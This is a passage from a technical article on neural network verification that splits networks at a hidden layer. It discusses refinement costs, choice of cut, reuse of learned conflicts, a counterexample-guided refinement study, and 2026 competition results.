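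(The earlier tolerance of 0.25 comes from the same formula. It measures distance by the largest difference in any one neuron, which makes the Lipschitz constant 2.)

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The half-space h1 + h2 ≤ 1 leaves a triangle that includes (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.5 away from R, more than the 0.35 the formula allows. But the suffix outputs only 1 there, and the proof succeeds. If the limit on y were 1, the margin would be 0 and the formula would allow no slack, yet the same half-space would still prove the property. This is because the formula is based on a change in the worst direction, while a well-chosen constraint leaves slack only in directions that don't break the property.

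A positive margin gives another way to guarantee that refinement ends. If a tool divides X into ever smaller boxes and uses interval arithmetic on each, the union of the resulting boxes at the cut comes as close to R as needed. Once it is within m/L, a complete suffix verifier can finish the proof. This argument fails when the margin is zero, as in Hjort and Rezine's example of the larger of two inputs, where halving never ends.

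Multiplying the constants of the layers in a deep suffix is a simple way to get L. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, L is 1,024, and a margin of 1 requires an interface set within about 0.001 of R. The smallest valid L may be much lower, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Using the product can therefore require a far more precise interface set than the proof needs.

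### What each round costs

In the worst case, a verifier has to check every on/off combination of the ReLUs. With 10 ReLUs in the prefix and 10 in the suffix, a proof about the whole network has 2^20 = 1,048,576 cases. A round that queries each half once has 2^10 + 2^10 = 2,048 cases, so 512 rounds have as many cases as the whole-network proof. With k ReLUs in each half, the two approaches break even at 2^(k−1) rounds.

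A round of refinement usually needs more than one prefix query. If the cut has four neurons and the tool tries to tighten both bounds of each, a round takes eight prefix queries, one realizability check and one suffix query. At 1,024 cases each, that is 10,240 cases per round, so the saving lasts for only 102 rounds. Larger cuts need more queries. CoVeNN's best setting tightens 128 neurons, which takes up to 256 bound queries per round for each part except the last.

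The loop that removes one suffix pattern at a time may need 2^10 rounds, each with a suffix query and a region query. In the worst case, it checks 2^10 × 2^11 = 2^21 cases, twice as many as for the unsplit network. The loop is guaranteed to end, but splitting the network saves work only if the loop finds a suitable interface set in far fewer than 2^10 rounds.

These counts can greatly overstate the work, because verifiers rarely visit every case. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, so about 10^90 patterns are conceivable, yet Koller and colleagues' verifier needed an average of 652 subproblems per query. Bounds settle the state of many ReLUs before any case split and rule out whole groups of cases at a time.

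Pruning can favour the unsplit proof. Suppose the running example's suffix also contains the neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.2). A verifier run on the whole network can show that h1 + h2 ≤ 1, so this neuron is always off and needs no case split. The square is a looser interface set that allows sums from 0 to 2, so the neuron could be on or off, and the split proof has an extra case to check.

In a larger network, this effect can eliminate the saving. If bounds leave four undecided ReLUs in each half, the whole-network proof has 2^8 = 256 cases. If a loose interface set leaves nine undecided in the suffix, the split proof has 2^4 + 2^9 = 528 cases before any refinement. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that uses the same effect. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes its properties harder to verify.

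Extra rounds add time but don't raise peak memory, so the break-even number of rounds is irrelevant if the whole network doesn't fit on the graphics card.

### Where to put the cut

If each round has one prefix query and one suffix query, the worst-case count is lowest when both halves have the same number of ReLUs. With nine prefix queries per round, as in the four-neuron example, an earlier cut is cheaper:

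| ReLUs in the prefix | ReLUs in the suffix | Cases per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 |
| 9 | 11 | 6,656 |
| 8 | 12 | 6,400 |
| 7 | 13 | 9,344 |

An early cut also makes the realizability check easier, because the prefix has fewer layers. But the suffix is longer, so it usually has more activation patterns to exclude, and small errors at the cut can grow through more layers. A late cut leaves a simple suffix but makes the prefix harder to check.

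Each neuron at the cut also adds two bounds to query. A tool can compare several cuts before choosing one. Running the network on some permitted inputs gives a sampled box at every layer at once. If the suffix fails on the box at one layer, the tool can try another layer or a different kind of constraint.

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) divide classifiers by label rather than at a hidden layer, so that each component scores its own group of labels. They ask whether the combined components still agree with the original network near its decision boundary, where a small change to the input can switch the label. The components must also be smaller than the original and differ enough from one another, since otherwise copies of the whole network would pass.

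In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Transformers for language tasks mostly kept their decision boundaries, but image classifiers often didn't. Cutting a network at a hidden layer doesn't change its function, because N2(N1(x)) is exactly N(x), and CoVeNN's proofs are all about image networks, so this result doesn't mean that image classifiers are harder to cut there. Lee and colleagues allow their components to disagree slightly with the original network and look for disagreement by testing selected inputs, so a proof about the components doesn't automatically hold for the original network.

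### Reusing work between rounds

Each suffix query in the loop is almost the same as the last one, but most verifiers start every query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that reuses some results from earlier queries. Whenever it proves that a combination of ReLU states can't lead to a violation, it records the combination as a conflict. For example, if the verifier has recorded "neuron 3 on, neuron 7 off" as a conflict, a later query that has switched neuron 3 on can immediately switch neuron 7 on too. A SAT solver keeps track of the conflicts and works out these consequences.

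A later query can inherit a conflict if it meets three conditions:

- It concerns the same network.
- Its input set lies inside the earlier one.
- Its set of bad outputs lies inside the earlier one.

The suffix queries in a refinement loop meet all three conditions. The suffix and the property stay the same, and the set I only shrinks, provided that the tool intersects each new set with the old one. Every conflict from an earlier round therefore remains valid.

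Whether conflicts from one prefix query can be reused in another depends on the order of the guesses. Suppose the verifier fails to prove h ≤ 0.9 but shows that h can't exceed 0.9 in some cases. In those cases h can't exceed 1.2 either, so the conflicts can be reused for a looser guess of 1.2. Conflicts from a successful proof of h ≤ 1.5 can't be reused for a tighter guess of 1.25, because h might still reach 1.4 in the cases they cover. Facts that depend only on X, such as h1 and h2 never both being positive, are valid in every prefix query.

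Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou and tested it on two tasks where the input set shrinks. In one, the verifier looks for the largest safe change to each of 1,000 handwritten digits. In the other, it repeatedly halves the input region for 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller:

| | Digits, from scratch | Digits, with reuse | Docking, from scratch | Docking, with reuse |
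| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 84.1 s | 43.9 s |
| Problems solved | 160 | 185 | 489 | 491 |

The speed-ups are factors of 1.35 and 1.92. The docking figures exclude 189 queries that the verifier solved without halving the region, so they measure the gain only on problems where reuse could help.

In a third task, which looks for a small set of pixels that determines the network's label, reuse reduced the average set size only from 848.5 pixels to 844.2. For the first 20 seconds or so, the version without reuse was sometimes slightly ahead, because recording conflicts takes time. A loop that needs only one or two short rounds may therefore gain nothing from reuse.

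The residual reasoning of Elboher and colleagues solves a harder version of the problem, in which the network changes between queries. A cut network changes only if the tool restores part of the prefix or moves the cut. A practical drawback of both their method and learned conflicts is that developers have to modify the verifier, whereas an ordinary split proof can use any sound verifier as it is.

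Even if the suffix verifier reused its results and never examined the same case twice, removing one suffix pattern at a time could still require, in the worst case, 2^10 region queries with 2^10 prefix cases each. That is 2^20 cases, as many as in the unsplit proof.

### A refinement method that brought no speed-up

Using a counterexample to choose what to refine isn't always better than choosing without one. *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks* (Demarchi and Guidotti, 2022) tests this approach in NeVer2, a whole-network verifier. The verifier first computes a loose set of possible outputs. If this set contains bad outputs, the method picks one at random and looks for an input that produces it. The search generates a cloud of inputs, keeps the one whose output is closest to the target, and repeats from that input.

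If the search finds no real violation, the method uses the resulting input to estimate how relevant each neuron is. It combines relevance with the size of the error in each neuron's ReLU approximation, chooses six neurons to treat exactly, and runs the verifier once more.

Demarchi and Guidotti compared two versions with NeVer2's existing "mixed" method, which also treats six neurons exactly but chooses them by approximation error alone. They used nine ACAS Xu problems that the loose analysis couldn't solve, all with true properties. The search is random, so they ran each new version ten times per problem:

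| Method | Proofs | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed, no counterexample | 9 of 9 problems | 10.4 s |
| Relevance times error, six neurons anywhere | 58 of 90 runs | 12.3 s |
| Relevance-weighted, one neuron per layer | 55 of 90 runs | 10.3 s |

Neither version was meaningfully faster, and both missed proofs that the mixed method found. Demarchi and Guidotti suggest that the rankings became outdated. Treating a neuron exactly changes the errors in later layers, and the mixed method accounts for this by choosing each layer's neuron after refining the previous layer.

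The result is weak evidence about the best possible use of counterexamples, because it comes from only nine problems and the method refines once instead of looping. But the explanation also applies at a cut. Tightening one neuron's range can change which neuron matters next, so a tool that ranks neurons by their effect on a counterexample should update the ranking as the bounds change.

### What unsplit verifiers can already do

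A split proof has to compete with whole-network verifiers that improve every year. The 2026 competition ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its regular track, with a time limit for each. These are the results for the four best tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| αβ-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
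| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools combine bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. None of the teams describes proving a prefix and a suffix separately, so the results provide a baseline for split proofs but don't measure how well they would perform.

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample with gradients, then tries bound propagation, and never splits into cases. It solved 46% of the problems. Splitting the proof can't reduce the number of on/off cases when the verifier needs none, so it makes sense to try these two methods on the whole network first.

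The quick search, SuperSimple, found 85% as many counterexamples as αβ-CROWN did, which supports searching for a real violation before refining anything. But it can't replace the realizability check, because it found none of the counterexamples that the designers of one problem set hid from standard searches. αβ-CROWN found 45 of them.

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and αβ-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. When Gopinath and colleagues produced their seven-minute split proof, the alternative was a much slower verifier. If a current tool can prove their property in seconds, splitting the proof would now make it slower.

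A network's size alone isn't a reason to split the proof either. αβ-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. In CoVeNN's experiments, both verifiers ran out of memory on much smaller networks with the same amount of GPU memory. The only reliable way to find out whether a proof fits in memory is to try it, because the answer depends on the network's structure, the property and the verifier's settings.

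Verifier errors are also a risk for loops with many queries. The competition organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, and one from αβ-CROWN, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. These counts don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples, and only a false proof would make a split unsound. A single false proof in a prefix query could remove a reachable value from I, and a loop may rely on hundreds of these queries.

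Some problems remain hard for every tool. One set contains 60 robustness problems for six image classifiers, chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty. αβ-CROWN solved 38 of them, and no other tool did better. When the designers ran it on all 60,000 properties they had chosen from, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, 2,994 timed out. Because time was the limit, these properties would be a good test of whether splitting a proof reduces the number of cases enough to make up for the time its extra queries take.
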